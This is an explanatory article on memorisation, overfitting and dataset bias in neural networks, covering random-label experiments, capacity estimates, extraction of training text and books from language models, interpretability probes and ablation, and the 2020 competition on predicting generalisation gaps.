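# Memorisation, overfitting and dataset bias in large neural networks, and what interpretability can detect of them

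## What memorisation, overfitting and dataset bias are, and how a network is inspected

Memorisation, overfitting and dataset bias are three ways in which a neural network can score well without having learned the task its builders intended. A network memorises when it stores information about particular training examples. It overfits when it adjusts to accidental patterns in the training data that will not recur in new data. Dataset bias arises when the way the examples were collected leaves a pattern in them that predicts the right answer but has nothing to do with the task. Ordinary testing catches only some of these problems, so researchers also look inside the network using interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute their outputs.

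### Training, testing and the gap between them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A modest image classifier has millions of them, and a large language model has billions. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the word fragments ("tokens") of a text, passes through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, weighting them by its parameters, and passes the result on.

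Training starts from random parameters and a set of examples with known answers. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. For a language model, the known answer is the next token of the text, and the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is zero when *p* is 1. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

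A low training loss proves little, since the network could have reached it by storing the answers. Builders therefore keep back some examples as a test set and measure the loss on those too. The difference is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = test loss − training loss

One experiment in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained text generators of about 165 million parameters on text from Wikipedia. At first, the loss on the training text and the loss on held-out text fell together. Then the held-out loss rose abruptly, opening a gap between the two, and the models began to copy out training text at the same point. Copying does not always show up in the losses this clearly.

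### Three faults

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) gives a simple example of memorisation. It generated 200,000 samples from the largest version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and examined the ones to which the model gave the highest probability. The model had memorised the entire MIT licence, a standard legal text that programmers attach to software. Reproducing training text word for word, or nearly so, is called recitation. The licence is a mild case, because it occurs thousands of times on the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, and a text that common is almost a general pattern. A model can also memorise a document because it is unusual. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that models trained on a large amount of text memorise a small number of documents, and that the most memorised ones contain extremely rare tokens, mostly ones that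 do not occur in English.

Overfitting also occurs in models much simpler than neural networks. Suppose ten measurements lie along a straight line, each slightly off because the instrument is imprecise. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all ten points exactly, so its training error is zero. But the curve swings up and down between the points, and an eleventh measurement could easily land far from it, because the polynomial has fitted the instrument's errors. It has also, in a sense, memorised the ten points. Overfitting and memorisation often occur together, but a language model can recite a licence without becoming worse at predicting other text.

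An example of dataset bias is a set of training photographs in which nearly every cow stands in a field. A network learning to recognise cows from them can predict "cow" from the grass about as well as from the animal. The grass is a spurious signal, an input property that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. More narrowly, it is a collection artefact, because it results from where people photograph cows. A decision rule that relies on a spurious signal is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) grouped several older ideas under that name, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. If anything, training favours the grass over the animal. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever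 Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a "simplicity bias", by which networks tend to learn whichever predictive cue is easiest to fit, and backgrounds and watermarks are often easier to fit than shapes.

### What a test set catches

Fresh data from the same source expose overfitting because measurement errors do not repeat. Fitting a curve to the particular errors in ten data points does not help it predict an eleventh, so the test error exceeds the training error.

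Suppose 95% of the cow photographs in a collection show grass and 95% of the other photographs do not. A network that answers "cow" whenever there is grass is right 95% of the time on the training set. The test set comes from the same collection, so the network does equally well there and the generalisation gap is zero. But it misses every cow photographed in a barn, where there is no grass. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) uses much the same example, with cows photographed at home. According to Delzer and Bender, validation and test sets often share the spurious signals of the training data, so the score stays high during model selection and evaluation but can drop sharply on data from elsewhere. A test set from another source would reveal the problem, provided somebody guessed what ought to differ in it.

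Test sets can also fail because of contamination, which means that the questions or their answers were in the training data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, note that even one copy of a benchmark in a language model's training text can inflate the model's score on that benchmark.

A test set can fail to reveal that a model has memorised a small number of training passages. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) further trained existing language models on a million short sequences at a time. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced exactly the next 50, and they excluded sequences the model could reproduce before this training. For one model of 1.4 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 0.015% on general web text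 to 4.6% on a collection of company emails. A rate of 0.015% is 150 sequences in a million. If the loss on those 150 fell from 3 to 0, the average training loss would fall by 0.00045, and the test loss need not change at all, because the test set contains other passages.

In the same paper, Borkar and colleagues checked this directly. They built a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorise, removed the 10% it ranked most at risk, and trained a second model on the rest. Memorisation fell from 0.039% to zero on web text and from 3.72% to 1.87% on computer code, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. The targeted removal raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on held-out text by at most 1.6%, so the two models would have looked nearly equal to anyone comparing only their test scores.

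Medical images give a similar result. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on top of RAD-DINO, an existing network for chest X-rays, and then tried membership inference, which means deciding whether a given scan was in the training data. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a training scan above an outside one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The attack reached 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a larger one with a hidden layer. The classifiers' diagnostic scores on new patients were 0.772 and 0.766 respectively, so these scores gave almost no indication that the larger classifier revealed far more about its training patients. The attack compared how 200 models behaved with and without each patient in their training data, and an outsider with fewer resources would learn less.

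### Why more data does not remove a bias

A measurement error or an unusual document affects one example. As the dataset grows, each example has less weight in the average loss, so storing it does less to lower that average. The grass in the cow photographs is a real regularity of the whole dataset, and a network that learns it has generalised correctly, but to the wrong population. Another million photographs of cows in fields would strengthen the evidence for that regularity. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) states that more data usually weakens shortcuts, because a simple cue is no longer enough to classify everything, but that this fails when the collected data share a bias such as similar backgrounds. Different data would help, such as photographs of cows without grass and grass without cows.

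Dataset bias and memorisation also respond to different treatment. A patient's sex, race or age can act as a shortcut in diagnosis. Askari and Golnari tested whether a network that encodes these traits strongly also exposes its training patients more. They erased from the representations whatever a linear classifier could use to recover the three traits. This narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often the model called sick patients healthy, but membership inference still identified training patients as well as before.

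### The tools of inspection

When an input passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. That list, treated as a vector, is the input's representation at that layer. Most of the interpretability tools work on these representations.

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input from the representation while the network's parameters stay frozen. If it succeeds on new inputs, the representation contains information about that property. The probe's simplicity matters because a complex one may infer features that the network itself does not use, a warning relayed in the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

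The *logit lens* shows what a language model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. Normally, an output matrix turns the last layer's representation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a middle layer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model receives the sequence A B C A B. The correct next token, C, may enter the top twenty candidates at layer six and reach first place only at the end. The results can mislead because middle layers may store information in a different format from the last layer.

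Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to separate these features. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features it extracts may have no causal role in the model.

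An *attribution map* is a heat map over the input that scores how much each pixel or word contributed to the output. One common version computes how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. Different methods can give quite different maps for the same prediction. Some maps barely change when the network's parameters change, which limits their use as explanations of the network.

The remaining two tools change the network's activations and measure the effect on its output. *Ablation* removes a neuron, a layer or a direction in the representation, often by setting it to zero. *Activation patching* runs the network on two inputs, copies chosen activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output shifts towards the first.

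### Information that is present and information that is used

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reported that networks can identify which hospital system took a chest X-ray with up to 99.98% accuracy. If a probe can recover the hospital from the representations of a network that diagnoses disease, that does not show that the diagnosis depends on the hospital.

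Suppose the last layer before the output holds two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The network computes its disease score from their sum, *x*₁ + *x*₂, while scans from the two hospitals differ in the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂. A scan from one hospital has the representation (3, 1) and a scan from the other has (1, 3). A probe that learns to take the difference gets 2 and −2, and identifies the hospital from the sign. The disease score is 4 for both scans because the network doesn't use the difference, even though the representation contains it.

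Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, made this argument using colours and shapes in place of diseases and hospitals. They concluded that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses the information, and compared it to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the difference between available information and causal use as well established. People still infer use from availability because probes are easier to run than tests of use.

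A real network shows the same separation. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of four standard views of a fetus an ultrasound image shows, and it reached 95.8% accuracy. Probes on its frozen representations could recover the hospital with an AUC of 0.77 and the scanner model with an AUC of 0.91, although the network had not been trained to identify either. The paper then compared the final layer's weight vector for each view with the probe's weight vector for each scanner. These vectors should line up if the network uses the scanner to decide on the view, but they were close to perpendicular. The paper explicitly concludes that the network does not use the scanner information, but it does not say the same of the hospital, so the evidence there shows only that the information is present.

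To test whether the method would detect a shortcut, the researchers created one by discarding images until about 70% of those for each view came from a single scanner. The classifier's accuracy stayed about the same, but the weight vectors became aligned, most strongly in a version of the network that also learned to predict the scanner. This is decent validation, but alignment does not show which of the two properties the network uses to infer the other, and the comparison covers only linear combinations at the final layer.

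How strongly a network encodes a feature is also a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) compared image models on a set of eye images. A linear probe explained 34% of the variation in age when applied to DINOv2, a general-purpose model, and 65% when applied to RETFound, a model for retinal images. Yet erasing age information damaged DINOv2's performance the most.

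Testing for use means intervening. If a probe has found a property along the direction *w*, one can subtract that direction from the representation *h*,

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

and see whether the output changes. A change suggests that the network was using the property, as long as the subtraction removed nothing else. No change is weaker evidence than it looks, Barez and colleagues point out, because the network may hold the same information in a second place or reach the same output by another route. The erasure may also be incomplete. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, linear probes could no longer read age after erasure and did no better than chance, while a small nonlinear network still recovered it from every model, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.80. A linear output layer could make no use of that remainder, but later nonlinear layers could. Activation patching comes at the question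 from the other side, by testing whether inserting the information is enough to shift the output. It requires a choice of layer and position, and an effect that sits somewhere else will go unnoticed.

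## How much a network can store, measured with random labels and random strings

A network with many parameters has room to store its training data but doesn't necessarily do so. Image classifiers with far more parameters than training examples have done well on new images, although the traditional view was that such models would fit each example individually and do badly on new ones. To measure how much a network can store, researchers trained networks on data with no pattern, so that a network could lower its loss only by storing individual examples.

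### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced each image's label with one drawn at random, then trained four networks separately on the true labels and the random ones. Two were small versions of the image classifiers Inception and AlexNet, and two were plain stacks of fully connected layers. The figures below come from runs without regularisation, the usual measures against overfitting.

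| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

Every network fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing (10%) on test images. For the small Inception, the gap between training and test accuracy went from 14 percentage points to 90, with the same network and training procedure. Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels and got 0.11% of the test images right.

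These results were awkward for statistical learning theory, which explained small generalisation gaps by limits on what a model can fit. One of its measures, Rademacher complexity, scores how well a class of functions *H* can match random labels σ*ᵢ* of +1 or −1 on *n* examples:

*R* = average over random labels of [ max over *h* in *H* of (1/*n*) Σ σ*ᵢ* *h*(*xᵢ*) ]

The theory guarantees a small gap when *R* is close to 0, but guarantees nothing when *R* is close to 1, because the model can then fit any labels. The networks in the table have *R* close to 1, yet they generalise from the true labels. The functions they can learn therefore do not form a simple class, so simplicity in that sense cannot be why they generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) draws the same conclusion ten years later.

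Regularisation did not account for it either. With weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and randomly cropped images, the small Inception reached 89.05% on the test set, only about three points more than without them. On ImageNet, regularisation raised test accuracy more, from 59.80% to 77.84%, but even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels.

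A random choice among ten labels carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the small Inception stored about 166,000 bits when it memorised 50,000 random labels. That is a tenth of a bit per parameter. The experiment gives only a lower bound on the network's capacity.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks also memorise real data. They trained a network 100 times from different random starts, each time for a single pass over the data. The network classified some real images correctly in almost every run and others in almost none, whereas images of pure noise were all about equally hard. If the network had been memorising each real image separately, none should have been much easier than the rest. The easy ones were presumably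 easier because they shared patterns with other images.

Arpit and colleagues then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this pattern to how each training step combines the parameter changes that would reduce the loss on individual examples. Correctly labelled images of frogs, for example, produce similar changes that add up, while the changes from randomly labelled images partly cancel out.

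Dropout was also more useful than the random-label results had suggested. Arpit and colleagues found that it could limit how well a network fits random labels while leaving its accuracy on real data about the same.

These results show that a network does not treat a real dataset as noise. They don't show that it stores no real examples, because the paper defines memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise. In one experiment, the researchers mixed noise into a set of handwritten digits, and larger networks did best on held-out digits. They suggest that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real examples.

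### Counting stored bits

*How much do language models memorize?* tried to measure the maximum amount a language model can store. Its method relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability *p*, a standard coding scheme can encode that text in about −log₂ *p* bits. A model that has stored the text gives it a high probability, so the scheme needs few bits to encode it.

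A model can also compress a text well because it has learned something general. The paper's example is a training sentence that gives 2¹⁰⁰ as a number of 31 digits. A model that can do arithmetic needs few bits for the answer, whether or not it has seen the sentence. The paper therefore compares the trained model with a reference model that stands for the general pattern in the data. The information that only the trained model supplies is *unintended memorisation*, and the rest of what it holds about the text counts as generalisation. In terms of probabilities, the estimate for a text *x* is

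unintended memorisation = log₂ max{*p*(trained), *p*(reference)} − log₂ *p*(reference)

Suppose the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻³⁰. The estimate is then that the trained model has memorised 120 bits of the passage. If the reference model also gives it 2⁻³⁰, the estimate is zero bits. The estimate depends on the quality of the reference model, because a weak one would make ordinary knowledge of English look like memorisation.

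Random strings remove this difficulty. The researchers made strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries exactly 11 bits and each string carries 704 bits. Nothing learned from one string helps to predict another, so the number of bits the model saves in encoding the strings is the number it has memorised.

They trained models built like GPT-2, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on differently sized sets of strings. Models with enough capacity stored the small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total stored rose to a plateau. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Across the models, the plateau was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

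Individual designs ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. The average is a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters. Storing each parameter in 32 bits of computer memory instead of 16 raised mean capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated capacity at around 2 bits per parameter.

A language model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper mentions a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, and estimates that text at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. That estimate looks low, because the text would take up about 38 terabytes at 127 characters for every 50 tokens, the average in another large text collection.

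Because text is compressible, a model's capacity is better compared with the compressed size of its training data than with the size on disk. Suppose that a good reference model can encode typical text at 3 bits per token. Storing 9.6 billion tokens exactly, or 0.06% of the training data, would then fill the 8-billion-parameter model's whole capacity and leave no room for grammar or facts. The capacity estimate is extrapolated a long way, from models of 20 million parameters to one of 8 billion, but it would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds for the larger model to be able to store most of its data.

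### When the data outgrow the model

The same researchers repeated the experiment with web text from which they had removed duplicates. Performance on unseen text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the set exceeded it. This is double descent, in which the test error rises and then falls again as the model or the dataset grows. They suggest that a model which can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, which produces general rules. The experiment doesn't show this mechanism, but a later section describes two much smaller networks in which the geometry of the change is visible.

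The ratio of capacity to data also governs the success of membership inference, in which an attacker tries to pick out training texts by their low loss. The paper fits a formula for this success to its small models and tests it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a score on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The attack scored 0.96 after the model was trained on 19 million sequences and 0.55 after 171 million. The formula predicts that the attack will do no better than guesswork on any model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, and the paper concludes that most modern language models have seen too much data for it to work reliably on an average text. This is weak evidence about how well the attack works on the few texts that a model has stored.

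### Which examples a model stores

The usual way to find stored text is extraction, which means prompting a model so that it reproduces training text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, fed models the beginnings of training passages and counted a passage as extractable if the model continued it with exactly the right 50 tokens. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Their main subject was GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Three things made extraction more likely:

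- *Model size.* Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points, in a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text.
- *Repetition.* The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, and the rate climbed steadily with the number of copies.
- *Prompt length.* The largest model reproduced 33% of the sampled passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

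To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. Its largest version completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. On a random sample of the Pile, which gave no extra weight to repeated passages, they estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model could reproduce at least 1% of the data that GPT-2 could not.

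The effect of size held only within a family of models. OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model from another family, reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile, but its developers had removed duplicates. That may explain the result, though Carlini and colleagues could not rule out small differences in the data as the cause. A comparison of two other models is more direct evidence that removing duplicates reduces memorisation. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, a model trained without exact duplicates reproduced 1.2%, while a model trained on all the data reproduced 3.6%.

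A passage that occurs 100 times counts 100 times in the average loss, but the model needs to store it only once, so repetition makes a passage more useful to store. Unusual content can also have this effect. The model already predicts text that follows the general pattern well, so storing that text reduces the loss only a little, while storing a document full of unusual tokens can reduce it a lot. This fits the finding, described earlier, that the most memorised documents in a collection without duplicates contained extremely rare tokens.

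Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that storing rare examples can also be necessary for accuracy. Real data often have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up a good part of the whole. Suppose a collection of bird photographs includes 200 rare species, each accounting for one photograph in a thousand. In a training set of 1,000 photographs, about 74 of these species will appear exactly once. If a network ignores the label of every one-off as a probable mistake, it will fail on those species, which make up 7.4% of new photographs. Memorising the single example gives it a chance of recognising the next bird of that species. The network will then also memorise any mislabelled one-off, because one photograph is not enough to distinguish a rare species from a labelling mistake.

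The argument depends on how long the tail is. It also concerns labels rather than text, and a language model could presumably write good English without memorising the exact wording of a novel.

### Whole books in open-weight models

Average rates are a poor guide to any particular work. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models with publicly downloadable parameters. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several of the models are known to have been trained on.

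The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This takes no sampling, because a single pass over the passage gives the probability of every token, and multiplying the last 50 gives the probability of the whole continuation. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, since a model that gave every token a probability of 87% would only just reach it. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted passage.

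Most models had memorised little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and still covered 43% when the researchers counted only passages with a probability of at least 50%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, coverage was under 0.4% in all the models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages across Books3, so the average alone would not have shown that it had memorised almost all of one novel.

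How much of a book a model stored depended on more than whether the book was in its training data. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of about the same size from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models typically stored more of a book than older ones of similar size. Coverage again depended on prompt length, rising from about 12.5% to nearly 80% for *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B when the prompt grew from 50 tokens to 800.

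The researchers tested whether a model could produce a whole book, since reproducing short passages does not prove that it can. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output using beam search, which tracks several probable continuations at once. They had to supply chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped. It produced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is identical.

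Exact matching misses passages that a model reproduces with a comma or a word changed. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by only a few tokens. Including these continuations raised the extractable share of Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data.

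### Whether producing a text proves memorisation

*How much do language models memorize?* argues that extracting a string from a model does not prove the model memorised it. A suitable prompt can make a language model output almost any string, and a model can give the right answer to a sum it has never seen. As the paper's training sets of web text grew, the share of training passages that the models could complete fell until it almost exactly matched the share for unseen passages, so the remaining extraction was due to generalisation alone.

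Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, agree that reproducing a text does not by itself prove memorisation, because a capable model told to repeat a passage will do so whether or not the passage was in its training data. Their remedy is to run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen, and to claim memorisation only for passages to which the model assigns a higher probability than any of that unseen text.

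They tried this on OLMo 2 32B, with 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the end of its training data and 5,000 from later entries. When the model had to produce ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the older passages, and the false-positive rate, measured on the newer ones, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one newer passage behind the second figure matched earlier text. A short match is thus weak evidence of memorisation, much weaker than a long one.

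*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) applies the point to a study that gave fine-tuned models 100 chances to produce short matches with a book. It argues that nobody can tell how much of the reported coverage is false positives without running the same test on books published after training.

The *Harry Potter* result does not have this weakness. The book study ran its procedure on novels published after Llama 3.1's training. In one of them, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, one trillionth of the threshold for extraction. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely quoted lines from a book that Llama had largely memorised.

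The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One compares the trained model with a reference model and the other compares training text with unseen text, but both subtract what general knowledge could have supplied. Their results are also compatible, because small models trained on deduplicated web text are unlikely to store any one passage, whereas a famous novel is quoted all over the web. The claim that extraction is unreliable evidence is right for short passages and contrived prompts, but wrong for 50-token passages when the results are compared with those for unseen text.

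Failure to extract a text is much weaker evidence that the model has not stored it. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author, and counted a passage as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any passage of the later book's own prose. For the books they tested, this threshold was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Passages above it covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages the model would almost certainly produce word for word within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, the same near-certainty would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. The 68.5% figure depends on how well the two books match, and a famous novel may be easier to predict simply because the training data contain summaries of it.

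Courts have begun to rule on whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that a German court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of its training pictures. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. Most of what Llama 3.1 70B appears to have stored of *The Da Vinci Code* would not count as a copy under that test.

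## Predicting overfitting from hidden layers without test data

Training accuracy does not distinguish a network that has memorised random labels from one that has learned from true ones. A test set does, but holding one out leaves fewer labelled examples for training. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of overfitting inside the trained network.

### Switching off units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether ablation could reveal memorisation. They trained networks on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with varying fractions of the labels shuffled. They then set increasing numbers of randomly chosen units to zero and tracked accuracy on the training images. Every network started near 100%, but those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on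 true labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that storing each label separately takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a common pattern, so removing a random unit is more likely to do damage.

To test whether the same effect appears in ordinary training, Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the random start, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy, where 1 means an identical order. When they chose the most robust network from a random half of the settings, its test accuracy was only about one percentage point below that of the best choice. This result is strong, but it comes from one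 dataset.

Dropout can make this ablation test misleading. Networks trained on random labels with dropout kept their accuracy until ablation removed more units than dropout had switched off during training, then lost it quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can copy memorised information to just enough units to withstand dropout during training.

They also asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class matter most. Their selectivity index compares a unit's average activation for its favourite class, *a*, with its average for all the other classes, *b*:

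selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating others, and in the CIFAR-10 networks it tended to do less (the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428). A "cat unit" is easy to interpret but may contribute little to the network's accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units matter a lot for particular classes, which is hard to see from overall accuracy.

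### The 2020 competition

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) made this problem a contest in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Entrants wrote a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number. The number had to be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap, which the organisers measured in error rates, and only the order of the numbers counted towards the score.

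The organisers trained nearly all the networks to about 100% training accuracy, so the gap between training and test accuracy was almost the same as the test error. Two networks with the same architecture could differ by up to 20 percentage points in accuracy on test images. The competition had eight tasks, each a set of networks trained on one image collection with different depths, batch sizes and other settings. Entrants could download two of the tasks. The organisers used two more for a provisional ranking and four hidden ones to choose the winner.

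A program could rank networks correctly for an uninteresting reason. If the deeper networks in a task happened to generalise worse, counting layers would be enough. The organisers therefore compared pairs of networks within groups that shared certain settings, such as depth. For each pair, let *G* record which network has the larger gap and *M* which one gets the larger number from the program. With the settings *O* held fixed, the score is

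score = 100 × (information that *M* gives about *G*, given *O*) / (uncertainty about *G*, given *O*)

The organisers calculated this for different choices of *O*, kept the lowest value, and averaged over the tasks. A score of 0 means the program's order gives no information about the true order, and 100 means it completely determines the true order. Ordering 68% of pairs correctly gives a score of about 10, and 87% gives about 44.

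### Clusters, blends and margins

The winning entry, which Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, multiplied two measures. One was the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how tightly the hidden representations cluster by class. For two classes, it takes the typical distance of each class's representations from their own centre, adds the two distances, and divides the sum by the distance between the centres.

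Suppose a layer represents each image by a single number. One network puts two cat photographs at 1 and 3 and two dog photographs at 9 and 11. The centres are 2 and 10, and every photograph is 1 away from its centre, so the index is (1 + 1)/8 = 0.25. A second network puts the cats at −1 and 5 and the dogs at 7 and 13. The centres are the same, but every photograph is now 3 away, so the index is (3 + 3)/8 = 0.75. Both networks can separate the training photographs perfectly with a boundary at 6, but the second would classify a new cat photograph as a dog if it landed only slightly beyond the training cats.

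With more classes, the index is the average of each class's worst ratio. If the first network also puts two horses at 13 and 15, the dog–horse ratio is 2/4 = 0.5 and the cat–horse ratio is 2/12. The worst ratios are 0.25 for cats and 0.5 for both dogs and horses, which average to 0.42. Multiplying every representation by ten would not change the result, so the index is comparable across networks whose activations differ in scale.

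A network that relies on a shortcut, such as the grass in the cow photographs, could also cluster its classes tightly, so tight clusters do not show that a network has learned the right thing.

The other winning measure was the error rate on blended training images. Natekar and Sharma averaged two images with the same label, pixel by pixel, and checked whether the network still gave the blend that label. Suppose a network has memorised a frog photograph wrongly labelled "cat". If that photograph is blended with one of a real cat, the network will probably not label the result "cat", because it has not memorised the blend. Blends of images from different classes would be less useful, because a network that has never trained on blends is likely to fail on them however well it generalises.

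Natekar and Sharma also tried margins. A margin is the distance from an image's representation to the decision boundary, where two classes get equal scores. If *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the network's scores for the two classes and *h* is the hidden representation, then approximately

margin = (*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*) / ‖∇*ₕsᵢ* − ∇*ₕsⱼ*‖

The denominator is how fast the difference in scores changes as *h* moves in the direction that changes it fastest. If the right class leads by 2 and moving *h* one unit that way reduces the lead by 4, the boundary is about half a unit away. Yiding Jiang, the competition's lead organiser, and colleagues showed in 2018 that the distribution of margins over the training images correlates well with the generalisation gap. They normalised the margins for the spread of the representations and used them to train a linear model that predicts the gap. Natekar and Sharma replaced that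 model with an average and measured the margins on blended images. A larger average margin predicts a smaller gap.

| Task | Images | Clustering × blending (winner) | Margins on blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (public) | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| 2 (public) | House numbers | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| 4 (provisional) | CINIC-10 | 31.79 | 43.22 |
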